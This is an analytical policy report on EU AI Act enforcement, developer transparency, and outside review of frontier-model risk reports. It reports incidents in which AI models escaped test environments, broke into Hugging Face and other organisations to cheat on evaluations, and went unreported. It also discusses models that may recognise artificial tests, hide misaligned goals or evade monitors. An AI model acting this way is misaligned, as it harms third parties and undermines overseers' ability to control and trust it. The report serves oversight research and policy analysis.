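Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that before 2 August 2026 the Office could engage with developers informally but could not compel them. The case of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, showed the limits of that approach. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Mythos. Anthropic had also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that once the Office's powers began, it would ensure it got access if needed.

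The Commission, acting through the Office, now has four powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the documents a developer must keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance | At any time, if it states the purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
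| Measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary; for risk reduction, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a failure to comply with any of the other three |

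Officials don't have to follow these steps in order. If they suspect a systemic risk, they can evaluate a model without first finding the developer's answers inadequate. They can also negotiate before they order anything. If a developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

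Press accounts differ on when a company risks a fine for not answering. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first sends a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The title of the August requests, "Simple request for information", fits Euractiv's version. In EU competition cases, a company can be penalized for a misleading answer to a "simple" request but not for leaving it unanswered, and the Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so a company that relied on the distinction would be taking a risk.

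An evaluation gives officials evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's account, as long as the developer can't watch the tests and adapt the model to them. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, commented on the Commission's draft rules for evaluations. It welcomed a provision that would let the Commission make developers switch off any logging that could track its tests.

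Article 93 could affect customers as well as developers. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw Astra from the EU market, the European lender in the previous section would need its fallback at once, even if its own tool had never caused a problem.

### The tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to cheat on the evaluation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of the models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and also told the AI Office.

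Anthropic made a similar announcement on 31 July, saying that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). On the same day, Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission was already talking to both OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Google announced on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

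An earlier incident is more awkward for regulators. In May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act requires. Requests for information are of little use for incidents officials don't know about, unless they ask the developer for a complete list of incidents.

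Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recorded more than 300 cases of AI "out of control" in July and 1,600 over the year, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. That total presumably includes many events far less serious than a break-in.

### What the Commission asked

Mätzler, the developers' lawyer, dates the requests to 24 August. Other outlets published their reports of the requests between 26 August and 1 September. Euractiv reported on Wednesday 26 August that the requests were made that week, which fits Monday the 24th.

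Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission's questions covered three themes. The first was security, including how developers physically protect the infrastructure behind a model so that neither people nor an AI system could steal it. The second was how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The third was how developers monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

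According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the Office had already explained to signatories of the Code of Practice, at the taskforce meeting of 17 July, how analysing a model's use can form part of monitoring after release. Such information complements the tests before release, because people may use a model in ways that no tester tried.

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said not every developer had received the safety questions, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. A company that received no request may therefore have answered the same questions informally. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

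Signatories of the Code should already have covered much of this in their Model Reports, which must describe security measures and the access given to outside evaluators. The Office may have found the Reports unclear, or it may have been writing to companies that had not signed the Code or whose first Report was not yet due. It may also have wanted to compare the answers. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, advises developers to check that their technical file, customer information, copyright policy and training data summary are consistent. An official who holds all four can spot contradictions that don't show in the public documents alone.

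Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named two recipients on 14 October, reporting that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report on a site about AI agent incidents, adds that the AI Office acted after judging the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

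If that is right, it is the clearest official judgment so far on whether developers' voluntary disclosures are enough for a regulator. But the claim comes from a second-hand account of one outlet's reporting, and it isn't in the remarks by Virkkunen that Bot Mutiny quotes. It also wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law, since a disclosure can be honest and still leave out what an investigator needs. The topics Virkkunen listed in October match those from August, so Euronews was probably describing the same requests.

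The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more in November. Uuk, summarising a report by the news site Rapporteur, lists the questions:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Answers to the first question could reveal cases like the one in May. The last question applies directly to GPT-6 Astra, and the Commission could use it to ask for OpenAI's unpublished limit on further loss of monitoring. It is unclear whether the November questions were formal requests under Article 91. A company can't be fined under that article for ignoring an informal request.

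By late November, the Commission appears to have only asked questions. In an open letter that Uuk described on 24 November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Reports up to early December 2026 mention no fine, and neither company's answers have become public.

American regulators have asked about the incidents too. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents on 14 October. These demands are compulsory requests, similar to subpoenas.

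### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but an accidental break-in fits that term badly, because the Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.

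Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption applies. In Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, he says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. He thinks it is a stretch to argue that a company has put an agent into service if it escapes during development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company sells a product or puts it to use, and that applying the Office's powers to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation.

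The Commission takes a broader view. It told Tech Policy Press, which published Soares's article, that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. A Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could act once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

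Those two positions can be reconciled, because a developer that plans to sell a model may have to manage its risks from the start of training, while the Commission uses its powers only after something has happened in the EU. The comparison with a virus is less helpful. It gives a reason to hold someone responsible for the damage, but critics see the AI Act as similar to a law on the sale of medicines, which would not necessarily govern the laboratory.

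The answer may also depend on which model escaped. The exemption covers only testing before release, so if OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU in July, the exemption would be hard to apply to later tests of Sol. Herbosch argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require developers to report future ones. Developers might not have to report a future escape that involved only unreleased models.

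The May and July incidents both happened before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Tech Policy Press reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". The developers' duties already applied in May, and when the Commission said that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident, it assumed that those duties covered tests. No court has decided whether the Commission can fine a company for what the company did or failed to do before August.

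OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in the EU, so the Office can ask how they secure and monitor those models whether or not the July tests were exempt. It would have to show that the tests were not exempt before it could fine a company for the escape of a model that was not yet on sale.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies have kept their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Regulators could check these promises without deciding who was responsible for the original break-in. Pandit considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools, but notes that a company can say it has fixed the fault or replaced the model. He wants regulators to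 spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer solves the problem.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the Commission already has the legal powers but that the Office lacks political backing, resources and expertise. However, the strongest power he mentions is restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open what officials can do about a model its developer has never released.

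### The public summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Developers of open models must publish one too, even if they are exempt from keeping the technical file. Developers fill in a template from the AI Office, in which they describe the main datasets, the sources of data collected from the web, and any use of customers' data or text generated by other models.

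Under the Act's recitals, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technical, and should help copyright holders exercise their rights without revealing trade secrets. For data collected from the web, the template asks most developers to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they took from each. A national newspaper could therefore expect to find its site on the list if a developer had copied much of it, but the owner of a small blog that isn't listed might still not know whether the developer had used it.

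Published summaries have varied widely in detail. Before enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates, while leading commercial developers had described their data only broadly. Euractiv also found that many developers had published little or no information.

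Some of the summaries may be lawfully missing, because the European Commission (2025) gives developers another two years to publish them for models released before August 2025. Digital Watch also reported that officials were still assessing whether some newer models had to comply immediately. Anyone checking a developer's compliance therefore needs the release date of each model, and may have to work out whether a new version counts as a new model.

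Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August copyright questions went to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered earlier informal requests about copyright. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. This is the closest figure to an official count of non-compliance, but it doesn't show how many summaries are missing, because it could include companies that published one and then ignored an informal question.

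Anyone can see that a developer has not published a summary, but only officials can find out that it has no technical file. Judging whether a published summary is detailed enough is harder, because readers can't tell which datasets it leaves out. To find the omissions, officials would have to request the technical file and compare the two, so a developer that publishes a vague summary to protect its secrets may have to explain them to officials anyway.

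### Does the Office have enough people?

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to Stan. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had said earlier in the year that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In September *The New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). These figures are close enough that they may describe the same group.

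If the Code's safety chapter covers 5 to 15 companies, as its drafters expected, 36 staff would mean between two and seven for each company. That might be enough to read the Model Reports and write detailed questions, but it seems too few for evaluations, because the staff would have to run their own adversarial tests while developers kept releasing new models.

The Office can call on outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser on model testing and other matters. ENISA provides support on cybersecurity, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe. The EU was also expanding the Office in late July, Fortune reported. But outside advisers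 can't fully replace permanent staff, who can follow a developer from one release to the next and notice when it contradicts an earlier answer.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reported. *The New York Times* attributed the weak enforcement partly to limited staff and budget.

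More evaluators would not stop developers from keeping incidents to themselves. Members of the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. The Office has opened a secure channel through which people who work with AI developers can report possible violations in confidence. An employee could use it to tell officials which incident to ask about.

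## Which parts of the confidential record have good reason to stay secret?

Developers have good reasons to keep some details from the public, but those reasons rarely justify withholding a whole document, and they are much weaker for withholding details from a regulator that must keep them secret. Each of the four main reasons covers different records and eventually stops applying.

| Reason | Records it covers | When it lapses |
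|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Architecture, mix of training data, training methods, plans for the next six months | When rivals know the information or no longer need it |
| Security | Working jailbreaks, unfixed flaws, defences around the model's weights | When the developer has fixed the flaw or replaced the defence |
| Integrity of tests | Questions, answer keys, sample inputs and outputs | When the testers retire the test |
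| Legal exposure | Incident reports, internal risk estimates, sources of training data | When nobody can still sue over the matter |

**Trade secrets.** The EU's trade secrets directive, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets three conditions for a trade secret: the information is not generally known or readily accessible in its field, it is valuable because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A developer's training recipe probably meets all three. A rival who read it could skip months of failed experiments, and the developer could never regain its advantage, because published information no longer meets the first condition.

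There is less reason to keep the amount of computation used in training secret. A rival could use it to estimate roughly what the training cost, but not to repeat the training, and AI21 Labs published its figure in 2024. A developer could publish only the order of magnitude, which national authorities receive under the Code's documentation form. That would protect most of the exact figure's value and still show roughly where the model stands against the AI Act's threshold. Partial release works less well for the mix of training data, because a description vague enough to be useless to rivals may also be useless to researchers.

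**Security** is the strongest of the four reasons, because publication can harm people who had no say in it, and it may take only one capable attacker. For example, if the Model Report's full list of protections for the developer's weights were published, a thief could see which defences were missing. The developer could instead publish the kind of attacker it has prepared for, such as the Code's ten professionals with up to €1 million, and whether an outside reviewer agreed. A well-defended company could do this safely. A badly defended one would still want to say nothing, but if all its competitors published, thieves could guess that its defences were weak.

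**Integrity of tests.** Published questions can end up in the training text of later models, which then score well from memory. Suppose OpenAI published 10 of the 60 questions in its test of tacit biological knowledge. GPT-6 Astra got 38 of the 60 right, or 63%. A later model that knew exactly as much but had memorised the ten would score, on average,

(10 + 50 × 38/60) / 60 ≈ 69%.

Six points could push a model over a danger threshold, or hide a newer model's drop in capability. OpenAI can avoid this by publishing the topics, the scoring rules and the experts' scores, and releasing the questions only when it replaces the test. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* mentions temporary redactions for the interim results of trials that are still blinded, meaning participants or researchers don't yet know who received which treatment.

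A frank account of an accident can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. For example, regulators need an internal explanation of why nobody at OpenAI stopped its models from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, so that they can prevent another attack. But an engineer who expects opposing lawyers to read that explanation will write it less frankly. OpenAI could publish the dates, the damage and the fix, and keep its staff's opinions about who was at fault in the confidential version.

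On its own, though, avoiding liability deserves the least weight as a reason for secrecy. Liability exists partly to make companies pay for the harm they cause, so avoiding it isn't a good reason to hide the harm. Companies can also present it as one of the other reasons. A developer that calls its list of datasets a trade secret may be more worried about copyright claims, and outsiders can't tell which concern matters more.

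### Why a claim of secrecy does not settle the matter

The definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover some information that buyers badly need. An embarrassing failure rate might meet all three conditions, since hiding it from customers could be worth a lot to a developer. But a company can't always avoid disclosing information by claiming it as a trade secret.

The Dun & Bradstreet case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. Yet the score it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

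The Court of Justice of the European Union left the data protection authority or a court to decide on the agency's claim. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. But the woman had no right to the whole algorithm. The judges wrote that a complex formula wouldn't be a proper explanation anyway, and that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This partial release would probably be more useful to her than the formula.

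The ruling applies only to people seeking an explanation of an automated decision about themselves. A journalist who wanted a Model Report couldn't rely on the ruling, and neither could a bank that wanted OpenAI's test results.

### Disclosure to regulators and disclosure to the public

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a post on an Oxford law faculty blog, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that the AI Act fails to distinguish between publishing information and showing it to regulators in confidence. Publishing a training method could let rivals copy it, but showing it to officials who must keep it secret should not. Gauci says Article 78 nevertheless lets officials request only what is "strictly necessary", a phrase it does not define, while companies need little evidence to claim a trade secret. He fears authorities will have to go to court before they can read a file. He would give companies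 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which officials would automatically get access in a secure setting.

This criticism is too broad for general-purpose models. Article 53 already separates the technical file, which goes to officials, from the public summary of training data. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company that withholds them, and signatories of the Code can't remove trade secrets from the Model Report. Gauci also attributes two statements to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling that aren't in it. He writes that Austria's financial regulator had met similar refusals, and that the court looked at where a model's effects are felt rather than where the developer built it. His point about procedure is stronger. Article 78 has no timetable for resolving a disputed claim, and developers release new models so often that a long dispute could outlast the model it concerned.

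The usual defence of Article 78 is that developers will hand over full files only if they trust officials to keep them secret. The Commission made the same argument about the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, after a journalist asked for a report that the social network X had written on its own risks. According to the *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that releasing the report would damage mutual trust and make companies reluctant to cooperate. The Ombudsman was not persuaded, and her *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (May 2026) points out that platforms are legally required to cooperate and face fines if they don't. She found that the Commission had committed maladministration by refusing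 access without assessing the report's contents, but the Commission did not accept her recommendation to assess them.

Her answer applies to AI developers too, now that the AI Office has enforcement powers. Before August 2026, the Office depended much more on their goodwill. Trust still matters because officials can't demand a document they don't know exists, and the code under which developers promise a Model Report is voluntary. A developer that expected its report to be published could meet every requirement while revealing as little as possible.

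The law also favoured disclosure more in the X case than it would in an AI case. The DSA requires platforms to publish their risk reports and justify any redactions, while the AI Act has no such rule for Model Reports. In merger and state aid investigations, EU courts let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents are confidential, partly because the laws on those investigations give outsiders no right to see the file. The Commission could argue that this presumption should also cover Model Reports. It already extended the presumption to DSA cases in 2024, and Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* criticises it for doing so without citing a supporting court ruling.

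Officials don't have to presume a document confidential even where the law lets them. Two drug companies argued at the Court of Justice of the European Union that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) should have presumed their reports confidential in full. The court held that an agency may always choose to examine the document instead, according to a summary by the law firm Jacobacci. The AI Office could therefore review a Model Report passage by passage if it had the staff.

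### What publication could achieve

Outside readers may catch things that a busy regulator lets pass. The Commission received X's report in September 2023, and X published a redacted version 14 months later. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had not contested what X removed, but a journalist thought X had blacked out key parts. The AI Office has few evaluators, so outside researchers might be the first to notice a flawed scoring method or a conclusion that the results don't support. The Office could then use its powers to get the underlying records.

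Publication also helps customers compare suppliers. A bank might get one failure rate from OpenAI and another from Anthropic under separate confidentiality agreements. It could compare them internally, but it couldn't ask another bank whether the figures matched that bank's experience, or show Anthropic a better result from OpenAI and ask for an explanation. Small buyers with little bargaining power might get neither figure.

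Small developers can also be at a disadvantage if regulators keep their own standards secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, September 2026) described a White House framework for reviewing frontier models, which large companies had read but the public had not. Open-source developers had little part in the preview, and a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. None of the four reasons for secrecy applies to most of such a document, because it belongs to the government and describes what officials expect.

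### Evidence from clinical trials

The EMA, which assesses medicines for the EU, began publishing the clinical reports behind its decisions in October 2016. Drug companies had feared that rivals could copy the reports and use them to win approval in other countries, according to *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*. Companies could propose to remove commercially confidential information but had to justify each removal to the agency.

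The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions and the agency accepted 109, or 24%. Only 134 pages ended up with a commercial redaction. The agency most often rejected proposals because the company had not justified its request well enough or because the information was already public.

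The agency accepted redactions of detailed laboratory methods, manufacturing details, supplier contracts and plans for future development. By the same standard, an AI developer could probably keep its training recipe and its plans for the next six months secret. It would have more trouble defending redacting a failure rate, because the agency's definition protects only a "legitimate economic interest" and officials can reject a redaction if the public needs the information.

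These figures suggest that companies claim more secrecy than they can justify, at least when someone checks each claim. They don't show that AI developers could safely publish 99.99% of their files. The count leaves out the changes that companies made to protect patients' privacy. A published training recipe may also lack the patent protection that drug companies often have. Clinical reports rarely help attackers, so the comparison is useful for trade secrets but almost no help in assessing the risks of jailbreaks or leaked test questions.

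Access to clinical reports has helped researchers, but the benefits are smaller than supporters might hope. In *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, researchers who had obtained reports before the policy began said their analyses would have been impossible without them. However, *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* cites evidence that researchers had published few re-analyses of trials, and that entirely independent authors had carried out only a minority of those. People who reuse trial data seldom set out to check the main result, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*. *EMA's proactive publication of clinical data a success* reports that 62% of respondents to the European Medicines Agency's survey of its website users worked in the drug industry and 14% in academia. If AI records attracted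 a similar audience, many of the readers would be competitors, who are good at finding faults but also at copying.

Publishing took a lot of work. In the first year, 14 of the 54 sets of documents failed the agency's initial checks, and 19 failed at the final stage. The agency had too few staff to meet its own 60-day deadline. It later suspended publication for everything except COVID-19 treatments and vaccines, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA To Restart Landmark Clinical Trial Transparency Policy In September*. The relaunched policy allows 120 days from the scientific committee's opinion, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's policy on the proactive publication of clinical data*. On that schedule, the public version of OpenAI's report on Astra would have come out after GPT-6.2 had replaced Astra.

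Having companies write both a confidential and a public version at the start could save time. In a presentation on the EU's clinical trial rules, Quigley of the EMA described a full version for regulators and a second one "for publication", without the confidential and personal data. An AI developer could submit both on launch day, and officials could check the differences later.

Experience with medicines also supports the worry that companies will write less down. In Pink Sheet's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*, Stephen Bamford, a senior official at the drug company Janssen, said that the safest way to keep confidential information out of a published report was not to put it in the report. Leaving out an irrelevant supplier contract does no harm, but it would do a lot of harm if an AI developer left out its safety team's doubts.

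Clinical reports normally follow an international guideline on what they should contain, which makes unfavourable results harder to omit. The Code of Practice also specifies the contents of a Model Report, but it gives developers more freedom in how they present their reasoning. A developer can easily tone down a judgement such as "we doubt that our monitoring works", but a result such as "the monitor caught less than 11% of the answers" is much harder to soften. Publication would therefore do less damage if it focused on required facts and left the frank discussion in the confidential version.

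### A public list of judgement calls

In November 2026, Martino Lena proposed a different kind of publication, a public list of value judgements with each developer's decision on every one. She calls the list a taxonomy and would add it to the next revision of the Code, following the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Officials would look for patterns, such as one company regularly deciding differently from the rest, and ask that company for its reasons, but they wouldn't prescribe the right answers.

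Besides OpenAI's decisions on refusals and monitoring in the Astra card, Martino Lena gives an example about access. Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, but a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to working with embedded outside evaluators. She accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that the public's safety shouldn't depend on a company happening to choose well.

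The list would contain no company's secrets, so the Office could publish all of it. Many of the answers would be harmless to publish too. For example, an entry on refusals might offer three options: count them as correct, count them as wrong, or leave them out. OpenAI would choose the first for its adjusted scores and SecureBio would choose the third. A buyer could then see that the two sets of scores aren't comparable without learning any test questions or anything about how OpenAI trained the model.

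Other entries would be more sensitive. OpenAI's limit on further loss of monitoring is the kind of judgement Martino Lena wants to expose, but a precise figure might show an attacker how much activity the monitors are likely to miss. OpenAI could give the figure to the AI Office and publish only that a limit exists, which measure it uses and whether the latest model is within it.

The taxonomy addresses the worry about legal exposure least. A signed statement that a company knew of a risk, considered a safer option and rejected it because of the cost would be very useful to anyone suing the company. Lawyers would probably rewrite such statements until they meant very little. Fixed options would help, because a company has to pick one even if its explanation is bland. The company could give its fuller reasons to the Office in confidence, though the public would then see what it chose without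 always learning why.

The Office would also have to review the answers. If ten companies each released three models a year and made 40 judgements per model, it would receive 1,200 entries a year. Software could compare the fixed options, but staff would have to read the explanations. The Office could sensibly start with a few decisions that strongly affect the published results, such as how to treat refusals, when to stop testing and which safeguards to run during each test.

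## Can outsiders check the confidential record?

Outsiders can check parts of the confidential record, usually on terms the developer sets. A third party signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the unredacted file or tests the model, and publishes its conclusion without the confidential evidence. The public then knows that an outsider saw the missing material and whether it supported the developer's claims. But the public still has to trust that the developer handed over everything relevant, and a reviewer who only reads about an experiment may not notice a mistake in it.

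Many of the published examples come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most advanced AI models.

### METR's review of an unredacted risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains how METR checked that argument. On 11 February Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft, including five passages the public version leaves out. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a first draft of its review two weeks later and published the review on 12 March, according to METR's *Updates*.

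METR examined the redactions separately from the argument. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the labels mostly accurate and thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, so readers of the public version missed little of the case.

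METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had significant doubts about Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was "uncertain" about that claim, partly because the model might recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them. METR also said it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a review finished before release could not have used.

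METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. It found the original answers in the public system card, so a careful reader could have made the same criticism without seeing confidential material.

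Other points did depend on private access. METR knew about methodological problems in one experiment only because Anthropic disclosed them. The experiment tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and Anthropic said it had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

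The review also improved the public document. After reading METR's draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two objections it had rated significant and six it had rated minor.

Under its confidentiality agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. It did not use the veto, and METR reworded only one minor point, to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. A veto is still a serious weakness, because a developer could publish the favourable reviews and block the rest. Anthropic reduced that danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way.

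METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that a different Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

### When the conclusion depends on redacted evidence

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The private central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

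The difference matters because Anthropic uses such measures to decide when a model needs closer attention. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but it found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version alone would not have shown how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two.

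METR published that review on 5 November alongside a much larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or

2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks,

which is roughly half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

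METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies speed up.

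Readers can therefore give METR's two conclusions different weight. The argument about Opus 4.6 barely depended on redacted passages, so readers could follow most of it themselves. For the November estimate, they mainly have to trust METR, which adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent reviewers could read the same file and disagree. Accountants, by contrast, can vouch for a company's books because they agree on how to measure profit. Cotra wants the evidence itself made public. Anthropic's objection that this would help rivals is weak for evidence that would reveal little about how to build a better model.

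### The Code's conditions for outside evaluators

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can't treat outside testing of their most dangerous models as optional. Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires them to have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must:

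- have significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models;
- have suitable information security;
- agree to protect commercial secrets, if they need access to any.

The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. It may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their express permission. Otherwise it could learn the evaluators' questions and train the next model to pass.

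A developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed for the same risk. It may also do without them if it looked early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

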